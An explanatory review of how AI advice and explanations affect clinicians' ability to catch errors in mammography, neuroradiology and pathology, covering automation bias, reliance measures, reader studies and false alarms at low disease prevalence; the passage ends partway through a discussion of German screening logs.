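# AI explanations and clinicians' ability to catch errors in medical imaging and surgery

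## AI advice in imaging and surgery, and how error-catching is measured

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to help clinicians read scans, find lesions during endoscopy and decide which patients need an urgent procedure. In nearly all of these uses, the software gives advice and a clinician makes the decision. This arrangement relies on the clinician to notice when the advice is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists explanations among the most commonly proposed safeguards. An explanation here means information, shown with the advice, about why the AI gave it. Experiments can test whether explanations help clinicians catch errors, but the results depend a good deal on what the experimenters count.

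Suppose a radiologist opens a mammogram that shows a small mass with irregular edges. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* describes BI-RADS, a standard scale that radiologists use to grade suspicion on mammograms, from 1 (negative) to 6 (cancer already proved by biopsy). The correct grade for this mass is 4, which normally leads to a biopsy, but the AI gives it a 3, which normally leads to another scan some months later. The screen might show only the AI's grade, or it might add a heatmap, a coloured layer over the breast that marks the regions that most influenced the model's output. If the colour sits on healthy tissue far from the mass, the radiologist has a reason to doubt the 3. If it sits on the mass, the meaning is less clear, because the model responded to the right spot but still rated it too low, and a radiologist could easily take the colour as reassurance.

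Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan ran a very similar comparison. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI categories, then with categories and heatmaps. The investigators had shifted 30% of the categories by one step without telling the radiologists.

### What the clinician sees, and when

AI advice can be a BI-RADS category or a score, such as a percentage for the suspicion of cancer. Systems often attach the score to a mark on the image. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which the software drew polygons around suspicious regions and labelled them with scores of 35% or 10%. In surgery, the advice can be an overlay drawn on the live video of the operation. Language models produce written diagnoses. Most radiology models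 help detect or measure lesions or help with a decision, while some newer ones help analyse a patient's history or write the report, according to Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies.

Some of these tools have done well in randomised trials, several of which Sánchez reviews. In a Swedish screening trial of about 106,000 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. Software that flags possible polyps during colonoscopy raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. AI advice also informs decisions made before a procedure begins. At four stroke centres, clot removal started about 11 minutes sooner with software that detected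 a blocked large artery on a CT scan and alerted the team by group message.

When the advice arrives also matters. Brady and colleagues distinguish several modes of use. In first-reader mode, the AI reads the image before the clinician does. In second-reader mode, the clinician reads the image first and then sees the AI's output. In concurrent mode, the clinician sees both together. Triage software sorts cases by urgency. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* tested first-reader mode. A radiologist received the AI's annotations and could validate them, dismiss them or add new ones. Some of the measures below require an opinion that the clinician formed before seeing the advice, which only second-reader mode provides.

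### Following and overriding

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice in place of one's own search and judgement. Researchers first described it in aviation. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* defines the two kinds of error it produces: errors of commission, which are acting on wrong advice, and errors of omission, which are missing something because the AI did not flag it.

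*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* counted omission and commission errors separately in an experiment with software that warns of dangerous prescriptions. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than participants who had no software. Omissions outnumbered commissions overall, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the test conditions. For a radiologist, the equivalent omission is missing a cancer in a region the AI did not mark. The absence of a mark is also advice, because it means the AI found nothing there, and a radiologist who reports nothing has followed that advice.

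To override is to decide against the AI's advice, rightly or wrongly. A clinician who overrides or ignores correct advice shows under-reliance. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to recall a woman for more tests, every case falls into one of four cells:

| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician overrides the advice |
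|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Right decision | Wrong decision (under-reliance) |
| **Advice is wrong** | Wrong decision (over-reliance: an error of commission or omission) | Right decision (the clinician catches the error) |

With more than two possible answers, the lower right cell can include wrong answers as well as correct ones. If the correct answer is 4 and the AI suggests 3, a radiologist who chooses 5 has overridden bad advice but is still wrong.

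None of this involves trust, an attitude that researchers usually measure with questionnaires. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that feelings of trust or confidence do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Someone may trust a system because it tends to agree with them. When a clinician says an explanation was helpful, that is therefore weak evidence that it helped them catch errors.

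### Why overall accuracy can hide missed errors

Many experiments report a single figure, the accuracy of clinician and AI together. That figure is a weighted average:

A = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Here p is the share of advice that is correct, a is clinicians' accuracy when the advice is right, and b is their accuracy when it is wrong, which measures error-catching. b has little weight in A because good systems are right most of the time.

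In a hypothetical set of 1,000 scans, an AI gives the right advice on 900. Without explanations, clinicians decide correctly on 90% of the scans with right advice and 50% of those with wrong advice. Explanations make both right and wrong advice more convincing, so clinicians' accuracy rises to 95% on the scans with right advice and falls to 30% on those with wrong advice.

Without explanations: A = 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 86.0%

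With explanations: A = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 88.5%

Clinicians gain 45 correct decisions where the advice was right and lose 20 where it was wrong. A paper that reported only A would make the explanations look successful, although clinicians now catch 30 of the AI's 100 errors, down from 50. At this value of p, a one-point gain in a offsets a nine-point loss in b.

Whether the explanations raise or lower A also depends on p, how often the AI is right. If the clinicians behave exactly the same but the AI is right only 70% of the time, the explanations lower A from 78.0% to 75.5%. With these numbers, the explanations leave A unchanged when the AI is right 80% of the time.

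Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work through the same problem for yes-or-no decisions and show that accuracy can rise even when people get no better at telling right advice from wrong. Consider a person who cannot tell the two apart, working with an AI that is right 70% of the time. If this person follows 70% of the advice at random, the expected accuracy is 58%. If the person follows all of it, accuracy rises to 70%. Schoeffer and colleagues also describe two hypothetical kinds of explanation that both raise accuracy from 50% to 60%. With the first, people follow only 30 recommendations in 100, all of them right, and override the rest, so they catch all 30 of the AI's errors but also reject 40 correct recommendations. With the second, people follow 90 in 100, override only correct recommendations, and catch none of the errors.

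Experiments outside medicine have found similar patterns. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several ways of helping people check facts. Some forms of help were the most useful when the AI was right and the most harmful when it was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out. Showing people only the search results and evidence, without the AI's verdict, helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that researchers should report responses to correct and incorrect output separately.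 That seems the minimum needed to assess error-catching, and a study that reports only A does not provide it.

### Measures that need a first unaided judgement

Even b doesn't show how the advice affected a decision. A radiologist who correctly rejects wrong advice may have deliberated or may have been certain all along, and one who makes a wrong decision might have made the same mistake alone. To separate these cases, an experiment has to record what the clinician thought before seeing the advice.

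Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures for this purpose. They ask participants to decide, show them the advice, and let them decide again. The first measure, relative AI reliance, is the share of initial errors that right advice corrects:

(first judgement wrong, advice right, final judgement right) ÷ (first judgement wrong, advice right)

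The second, relative self-reliance, is the share of correct first judgements that survive wrong advice:

(first judgement right, advice wrong, final judgement right) ÷ (first judgement right, advice wrong)

If a radiologist is at first wrong on 20 scans that the AI gets right, and changes to the right answer on 12, the first measure is 60%. If the radiologist is at first right on 10 scans that the AI gets wrong, and keeps the right answer on 7, the second measure is 70%. With perfect reliance, both would be 100%.

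Schemmer and colleagues used the measures to test explanations on 199 online participants who judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Half of the AI advice was wrong. Highlighting the words that had influenced the model raised the first measure, acceptance of good corrections, from 29.6% to 38.9%. The second measure, resistance to bad corrections, did not change significantly (71.9% to 69.5%).

How often people resist wrong advice should be read alongside how often they accept correct advice. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) gave 46 lay participants two tools for telling colds, influenza and dengue apart, one balanced and one heavily biased towards dengue. Participants kept 75% of their correct first judgements against wrong advice from the biased tool, compared with 58% with the balanced one. But after a wrong first judgement, they switched to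 correct advice only 12% of the time with the biased tool, compared with 55% with the balanced one. Many had more or less stopped listening to the biased tool, so the 75% doesn't show that they were more vigilant.

The measures exclude every case in which the first judgement and the advice agree, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI in those cases. This is reasonable, but in medicine it can leave out serious errors. If a radiologist and the AI both overlook a cancer, a simple tally of final decisions counts the case as over-reliance, while the switching measures omit it. Schoeffer and colleagues object instead to requiring a first judgement, because many real decisions involve no separate judgement before the AI's output appears, and because people who have committed to an answer may cling to it. A study that requires a first judgement may therefore make clinicians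 look more independent than they would be with the advice already on the screen.

In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers. The results may therefore not apply to radiologists and surgeons, though the same measures can be used to study them.

### Reader studies and planted errors

Most evidence about clinicians comes from reader studies, experiments in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of cases whose true answers are known. Often the same clinicians read the same cases with and without AI, some weeks apart so that they forget the images. Pesapane's team left at least a month between sessions, AuntMinnieEurope reports. The true answer may come from a biopsy or later follow-up, but sometimes it is only expert opinion. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, ten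 radiology residents changed their BI-RADS category in 9.7% of readings after they saw the AI output, and the investigators judged those changes against an expert consensus. Such a study can show whether residents moved closer to the experts, but not whether they found more cancer.

Measuring b precisely is hard when the AI makes few errors. If an AI is right on 95% of 200 mammograms, each radiologist sees only ten wrong outputs, and a single changed decision moves that radiologist's b by ten points. Investigators therefore plant errors to get a larger sample. Pesapane's team shifted 30% of the categories, which gave each radiologist 60 wrong outputs.

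Experiments that include more wrong advice than clinicians would see in practice can't directly measure how often such advice misleads them in practice. Suppose radiologists follow a third of the wrong advice they receive. It would mislead them on 10% of all cases in an experiment where 30% of the advice is wrong, but on only 1% in a clinic where 3% is wrong. The 1% figure also assumes that radiologists follow the same share of wrong advice in both settings, which is doubtful. Radiologists who rarely see wrong advice have less reason to look for it, and those in an experiment know that no patient depends on their answer.

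Sánchez applies this reasoning to a mammography experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, in which radiologists of every experience level often followed wrong BI-RADS categories. The first ten categories were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The "AI" was a simulation. Sánchez concludes that the experiment shows radiologists to be susceptible to wrong advice without estimating the size of the effect in routine screening. (Nor was the advice wholly unexplained, since pictures of the interface in ITN Online (2023) include a heatmap that readers could turn off.)

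The mix of patients is artificial too. Half of the mammograms in the Milan study showed cancer, compared with fewer than 1% in screening. Investigators can reweight their results, as the double-reading study did to match a population in which 0.6% of women have cancer. Reweighting corrects the proportion of cancer cases but not the behaviour of readers who have come to expect cancer in half of the images.

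Planted errors pose a further problem for research on explanations. If an investigator changes a category from 4 to 3 but leaves the model's heatmap unchanged, the heatmap still explains the 4. A radiologist may then catch the error because the heatmap does not match the category. When the model itself wrongly assigns a 3, the heatmap explains that 3, so this clue may be missing.

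## When clinicians follow unexplained advice that is wrong

Wrong advice misleads clinicians either by marking the wrong thing or by failing to mark disease. A radiologist may take a normal loop of artery for an aneurysm because the software has outlined it, and a surgeon may trust an overlay that sits in the wrong place. When the software leaves disease unmarked, the radiologist searches the image less thoroughly, or takes a doubtful shadow less seriously, and reports a normal scan. A clinician who doubts a false alarm can re-examine the marked spot, but checking for a missing mark means searching the whole image again.

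### Cancers that the software did not mark

Radiologists worked with fallible software long before current AI. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks possible signs of cancer on a mammogram for the radiologist to judge. In a British trial of one such system, 50 readers interpreted 180 cases with and without the marks. The marks made no significant difference to the readers' average performance. But a later analysis found that they had both good and bad effects, depending on the reader's sensitivity and the difficulty of the case, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers*.

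Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, studied what readers do when the software fails. The trial contained only about 16 cancers that the software had missed, so they assembled a new set of 60 cases with 30 cancers, 20 of which the software had missed. Twenty readers from the trial read the set with the software's output and recalled only 52% of the women with cancer, when readers in practice usually recall around 80%. To check whether the cases were simply hard, Alberdi and colleagues gave them to 19 other readers without the output, who recalled 68% of the women with cancer.

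| What the software did | Cancers recalled by readers with CAD | Cancers recalled by readers without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer (10 cases) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only the wrong places (11 cases) | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing (9 cases) | 21% | 46% |

Six of these cancers were probably undetectable on a mammogram. Leaving them out raised the figures in the bottom row to 33% and 54%, which narrowed the gap only slightly. The larger weakness is that the two groups were made up of different readers, who were not randomly assigned. Readers with CAD also recalled somewhat fewer of the correctly marked cancers and somewhat fewer healthy women, which suggests they were less inclined to recall anyone. That might explain a gap of nine points, but it would not easily explain one of 25.

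Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers may have searched less carefully when they saw no marks, or may have noticed the abnormality but dismissed it because it was unmarked. The second habit is understandable. In an earlier evaluation the software had placed about two marks on the average case, so a case with none stood out as probably normal. But the readers were slow to notice how badly the software was now performing. It had missed two-thirds of the cancers, yet five of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire thought its marks were more useful than in the original trial because fewer of them were distracting.

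American hospitals adopted CAD on a large scale, and the first results from routine care suggested that false alarms had increased. At seven facilities that introduced CAD between 1998 and 2002, specificity (the share of women without cancer whom readers correctly clear) fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity (the share of cancers that readers catch) did not change significantly. A later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms, summarised by NEJM Clinician, found a much smaller fall in specificity, from 91.9% to 91.4%, and again no gain in sensitivity.

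*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 mammograms that radiologists read with CAD and 129,807 that they read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and specificity was almost identical. But among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both ways, sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup result. Half of these radiologists used CAD for at least 93% of their mammograms, and some used it at one site but not at another, so other differences between sites may have affected the result.

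These studies report overall performance, so they cannot show what radiologists did with the cancers that CAD failed to mark. They do show that software that was highly sensitive on its own gave radiologists little or no measurable help. Lehman and colleagues calculate that, on the most optimistic view, CAD would reveal one extra cancer per 1,000 women while placing 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. Radiologists who have to dismiss that many marks will probably dismiss some correct ones too.

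### Where readers look when the AI misses a cancer

When an AI system is more accurate, a missing mark is more persuasive because it is more often correct. Taib, Partridge and colleagues studied this with a current commercial system and eye-tracking cameras in *Automation bias in action*, published in full in *Radiology* in July 2026. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and read them again with it six weeks later. The AI scored suspicious regions from 0 to 100 and outlined those that scored 10 or more. It had missed a cancer in 14 cases and marked something harmless in another 14.

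On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. A typical reader therefore recalled five or six of these women with the AI, down from ten.

On the missed cancers, the cameras recorded 0.44 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) per second with AI and 0.47 without it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes Taib's view that readers searched less and paused less often when the AI failed to highlight the right area, and so did not detect the lesions. This is plausible, but the fixation rate fell by about 6%, while sensitivity nearly halved. An average rate also doesn't show whether readers looked at the cancer itself. Some may well have looked straight at it and dismissed it because it had no outline, which would be the second mechanism that Alberdi and colleagues proposed.

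On the 14 false-alarm cases, median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it, even though the AI's marks were wrong. AuntMinnie describes one normal mammogram on which the AI drew three outlines, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something as suspicious when they read it without AI, but only two did so with it. Perhaps the low scores reassured them. A score of 10 out of 100 suggests little cause for concern, and it counts as a false alarm here only because the system displayed every score of 10 or more.

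Alternatively, readers may have become more reluctant to recall anyone by the second session. They recalled fewer women in both groups of wrongly assessed cases. All of them read without AI first, so the design cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the session. But the drop was larger for the missed cancers (32 points, against 18 for the false alarms), so a general shift probably doesn't fully explain the result.

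Hall takes the false-alarm result as a sign that radiologists handle wrong marks well and maintain good specificity. That seems generous, because a typical reader with AI still recalled more than half of these healthy women. Readers' fixations on these cases were also slightly shorter with AI (0.54 seconds, down from 0.56), which Taib's team interpreted as a more superficial review. Correct AI output did not change how they fixated.

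Lowering the threshold would make the AI mark more cancers, but extra marks take time to read. AuntMinnie reports a median reading time of 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more. The investigators want fewer missed cancers without an increase in marks.

The task affects whether AI narrows a radiologist's search and whether that is harmful. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Jessie Gommers and colleagues tracked radiologists' eyes on the mammograms of 150 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists were more accurate with AI. They also spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast, as AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes. This habit would be harmful if the cancer lay outside the flagged areas. On chest X-rays,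 a pilot study, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, found that radiologists took longer and looked over more of the lungs when the software's boxes were on the image.

*What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (Pesapane) compares the July experiment with one that appeared a week later, in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists. It attributes the contrast to the human reader. The two results may conflict less than that suggests, because the fall to 39% concerns only cancers that the AI missed. An AI that finds most cancers can raise the overall detection rate while making radiologists less likely to catch the ones it misses.

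### Wrong categories and wrong numbers

A category for the whole mammogram doesn't give the radiologist a particular spot to check. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of advice on 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, using a simulated AI that suggested the wrong BI-RADS category for 12 of 40 mammograms.

When the suggested category was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose it about 80% of the time. On the 12 mammograms where it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%.

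These effects are among the largest in the field, but they come from comparing right advice with wrong advice, not AI with no AI. Some of the 60-point gap among inexperienced radiologists may come from the help that correct suggestions gave them. Some of the errors counted in the experiment would also rarely matter to a patient, such as confusing category 1 (a negative mammogram) with category 2 (a benign finding), although confusing categories 3 and 4 can delay a biopsy.

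When an AI gives a wrong percentage, a clinician can move their own estimate part of the way towards it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of cells that were tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The advice was partly explained, because the screen also showed example images and the cells that the AI had detected. The errors were the model's own. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and much less accurate on the others.

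Anchoring is the tendency of a number that people have seen to pull their own estimate towards it. Researchers often measure it as the weight of advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Rosbach and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 560 AI-assisted estimates to measure how much each one depended on the pathologist's first estimate and how much on the AI's. If a pathologist first says 20%, sees 40% from the AI and settles on 30%, each has a weight of 0.5. Across all the estimates, the weights were 0.55 for the pathologist's first estimate and 0.44 for the AI's. For images with a ten-second countdown, they were 0.50 and 0.48.

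Moving about halfway towards a second opinion is reasonable if the opinion is independent and about as good as one's own. But the experts also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was less accurate than their own, although they moved less.

These shifts matter most near a cut-off. Direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues counted how often experts crossed that threshold to agree with the AI. The experts crossed it 67 times, 29 times to the correct side and 38 times to the wrong one. Their average error still fell with AI, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points on images without a countdown.

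The 38 wrong switches are 7% of all 560 assessments. That figure understates how readily the experts followed wrong advice, because the 560 include every case in which the AI was right. But some of the 38 would have happened without AI, since experts are not perfectly consistent. In the British CAD trial, about 28% of recall decisions differed between a reader's two readings of the same case, and Alberdi and colleagues could not rule out chance as the reason.

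There were 19 wrong switches under the time pressure of the countdown and 19 without it. But the estimates involved missed the true value by more under time pressure, by an average of 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4.

AI also raised the pathologists' confidence by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. Such confidence may have little to do with the image. When radiology residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* changed their confidence but not their BI-RADS category, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

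### Wrong advice from a colleague

The term "automation bias" implies that people defer to machines in particular. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, tested this by changing only the label on the advice. They gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Human experts wrote all the advice, but about half of the participants read that it came from an AI and the rest that it came from an experienced radiologist. Two of the eight suggestions were wrong.

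Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it. However, wrong advice sharply lowered diagnostic accuracy in both groups of physicians, and labelling the advice as coming from an AI made no significant difference. A radiologist who expresses scepticism about AI may therefore follow its advice as readily as anyone else.

Among the radiologists, 28% rejected both wrong suggestions and 28% gave a wrong diagnosis both times. Gaube and colleagues call the second group susceptible, but two cases are too few to classify a person that way. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of catching each error, about a quarter would fall into each group by luck alone. Differences between the X-rays seem to have mattered more. Wrong advice was particularly harmful when the abnormality lay behind the heart or at the top of a lung, where readers often miss abnormalities anyway.

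The source did appear to matter in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, which used AI as the first reader. Second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the correct final decision when a wrong first opinion came from the AI as when it came from a human. However, the AI and the human first readers had made different mistakes, and the AI's may have been easier to spot. The experiment by Gaube and colleagues avoids that problem, and it suggests that much of what researchers call automation bias is a general tendency to go along with advice. But it covers only advice that names a diagnosis, so it doesn't show whether a colleague who reports nothing would discourage a search as much as software that marks nothing.

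### What experience protects against

Experience helps most with false alarms. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine radiologists read 20 scans of the brain's arteries with and without a commercial AI, at least four weeks apart. The AI raised a false alarm on ten scans, usually by marking a harmless vessel loop or a funnel-shaped widening where a small artery branches off. Three readers were residents with a year or less of neuroradiology, three were board-certified radiologists and three were board-certified neuroradiologists.

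Each group made 30 judgements about the falsely marked vessels. Without AI, the residents rated an aneurysm as certainly absent in 19 of the 30, but with the false marks they did so in only seven. The middle group went from 18 to 14, a change that could be due to chance, and the neuroradiologists stayed at 19. The residents also recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of these findings, up from nine. The neuroradiologists presumably know these harmless variants well enough to recognise them even when the software marks them.

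The same readiness to believe the AI also helped the residents find real aneurysms. They found 69% alone and all of them with the AI's help, whereas the neuroradiologists found 94% alone and had little to gain. But half of the scans in this experiment contained an aneurysm, and in practice about 2% of people have one. With the accuracy Kim and colleagues take from earlier research, an AI reading 1,000 scans would correctly flag about 18 people and falsely flag about 162. Residents who order an MRI for most false alarms would then order many unnecessary MRIs. Experts might order some too, since a few of the more experienced readers said that in practice they might follow up a mark they did not believe, to avoid legal trouble.

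Dratsch and colleagues highlight an effect of experience on radiologists' bias towards AI suggestions that were too high. On their measure of this bias, inexperienced radiologists scored 4.0, moderately experienced ones 2.4 and very experienced ones 1.2. In the pathology experiment, experts with more than 15 years' experience relied on the AI less than those with fewer than five, by about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. They relied less on both right and wrong advice, so they could also reject good corrections. Gaube and colleagues found that radiologists with more years of practice diagnosed more accurately, but neither experience nor anything else they measured predicted who would follow wrong advice.

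There is much less evidence that experience protects against missing marks. The readers whose sensitivity fell to 39% had a median of 14 years' experience with mammograms, but little with AI. Greater familiarity with AI might not help. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced colleagues who are used to an accurate system may overlook a change in its performance after a software update.

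The neuroradiologists in the aneurysm experiment may have faced the same risk. False marks did not sway them, but they spent 118 seconds on a scan with AI instead of 154, a 23% reduction that was close to the residents' 28%. Many of the readers assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the software to miss very little, and they showed little concern about aneurysms it might overlook. Kim and colleagues did not test any scans in which the software missed an aneurysm, so nobody knows whether reading faster would have led the neuroradiologists to miss it too.

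## When clinicians override unexplained advice, rightly and wrongly

When a radiologist dismisses a correct mark on a tumour, the patient is no better off than if the software had missed it. Radiologists who used computer-aided detection (CAD) often did this. In *Clinically missed cancer*, Nishikawa, Schmidt and colleagues (2012) had eight radiologists read 300 mammograms with and without CAD. In 66 of these cases, radiologists had missed a cancer in routine practice. When CAD correctly marked one of these cancers, the eight readers ignored the mark 71% of the time on average.

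With the software, the readers' sensitivity still rose by 9.9%, and they recalled 12.1% more women. Radiologists had already missed all 66 cancers, so readers would probably dismiss fewer correct marks on ordinary cancers. But a second opinion is most useful for cancers that are hard to detect.

Radiologists were usually right to dismiss a CAD mark. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review of the technology, cites an early study in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of CAD marks and still found 19.5% more cancers after they began using the software. But a CAD mark shows a location without giving a reason, so a mark on a cancer looks like any other. To tell it apart, the radiologist has to look again at tissue that may already have seemed harmless, while expecting from experience to find nothing.

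### Why most alarms are false when a disease is rare

False alarms outnumber true ones even when software is fairly accurate, provided that the disease is rare enough. *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024) evaluated software that looks for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. The setting was an American service whose radiologists read scans remotely. About 2.7% of the scans showed a bleed. The software flagged 75.6% of the scans with a bleed and correctly left 92.1% of the others unflagged. For every 10,000 scans, those rates give roughly these numbers:

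| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI flags the scan** | 204 | 769 | 973 |
| **AI does not flag it** | 66 | 8,961 | 9,027 |
| **Total** | 270 | 9,730 | 10,000 |

A flag raises the chance of a bleed from 2.7% to 21%, which is well worth a second look, even though about four flags in five are false. A radiologist who rejected every flag without looking would be right 79% of the time, but would harm the patients whose bleeds only the software had found.

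If half of the scans showed a bleed, 91% of the same software's flags would be right. In several of the experiments on automation bias, about half of the cases showed disease, so the results may understate how readily radiologists dismiss alarms in practice.

Better software helps less than one might expect, because even an accurate tool can raise mostly false alarms when a condition is rare. *ESR Essentials*, a European guide to performance metrics, describes a tool that detects blood clots in the lungs with 94% sensitivity and 95% specificity. If 3% of patients have a clot, 63% of the tool's alarms are false.

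When a condition is rare, even accurate software can raise mostly false alarms, and radiologists who do not expect this may conclude that it is broken. *Implementing an AI algorithm in the clinical setting* (Scaringi, McTaggart and colleagues, 2024) describes an emergency department's trial of a tool that detects blocked large arteries in patients with suspected stroke. Over about four weeks, the tool found both of the blockages among 48 patients and raised four false alarms. Two-thirds of its alarms were therefore false, whereas the manufacturer had reported that 95–98% were right. About half of the patients in the manufacturer's groups had a blockage, compared with 4.1% at the hospital. The tool was about as accurate as advertised, but the radiologists thought it inaccurate and the hospital stopped using it. Two blockages are too few to establish the tool's sensitivity, but the low prevalence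 would have much the same effect on the share of false alarms in a larger group.

### What users of the haemorrhage tool report

In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, Del Gaizo (2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who used the same haemorrhage software in their daily work. Only 18.5% agreed that false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and about a third agreed that the time they spent on false alarms outweighed the benefits. Only 32.3% agreed that the software correctly identified most haemorrhages, although it had flagged about three-quarters of the bleeds that radiologists in the service reported. Perhaps the many false alarms had lowered their opinion of the software as a whole.

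About half of the 65 radiologists surveyed said they trusted the AI when it agreed with them, but only two said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. Radiologists who behaved this way would never let the software correct a mistake. They may not behave this way, however, since in the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists who rated AI advice as poorer were no less likely to follow it. Nearly a third of those surveyed said that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their own decisions, and a similar share felt legally exposed if they overrode the AI.

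The answers on vigilance are harder to believe. Only four radiologists (6.2%) said they checked a scan less thoroughly when the AI classified it as negative. Few professionals would want to admit this, even anonymously, and some may not notice that they do it. Del Gaizo treats the figure only as a self-report. It is weak evidence against the findings of the eye-tracking experiment by Taib's team, in which experienced readers missed many more cancers when the AI had not marked them.

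Radiologists blamed many of the false alarms on calcification, patient movement and artefacts next to the skull. Some asked for the software to mark the location of a suspected bleed more precisely. This seems sensible, because a radiologist could quickly dismiss a flag on a known calcification and take one elsewhere more seriously. Del Gaizo suggests that clearer localisation, an indication of confidence or other context might make conflicting alerts more useful, but the survey did not test any of these.

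### Overrides that left a record

A radiology report gives the radiologist's conclusion and doesn't normally list AI advice the radiologist rejected. Researchers can look for overrides by comparing reports with the AI's output, but they need another way to tell whether the radiologist or the AI was correct.

In the haemorrhage service, radiologists reported bleeds on 384 scans that the AI had not flagged, and found no bleed on 4,464 scans that it had flagged. These overrides may not all have been correct. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*, which covers haemorrhage software, notes that the evaluation took the radiologist's report as the truth, although two senior radiologists cross-referenced the AI's outputs. If a radiologist wrongly dismissed a flag and nobody noticed, the flag counted as false. Radiologists spent an average of 9 minutes 40 seconds on a falsely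 flagged scan, about a minute longer than on an unflagged scan without a bleed.

*Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies* compared AI software with the original radiology reports on 4,946 head scans from 18 hospitals. An independent, blinded neuroradiologist reviewed the 162 scans on which they disagreed and found a bleed on 62. The radiologists had reported 33 of these bleeds and the AI had detected the other 29. Most of the remaining disagreements were false alarms by the AI. Someone who always sided with the radiologist would usually have been right, but would have missed 29 bleeds. The comparison was retrospective, so it doesn't show that any radiologist saw the AI's advice and rejected it.

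German breast screening has produced a much more detailed record. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed more than 460,000 women, about 261,000 of whom had at least one radiologist who used an AI-supported viewer. The viewer tagged the least suspicious mammograms as normal. If the radiologist judged one of the most suspicious mammograms unsuspicious, the viewer's "safety net" showed an alert with a suggested location, and the radiologist had to accept or reject it. The log therefore contains the radiologist's first judgement, the AI's advice and the radiologist's response.

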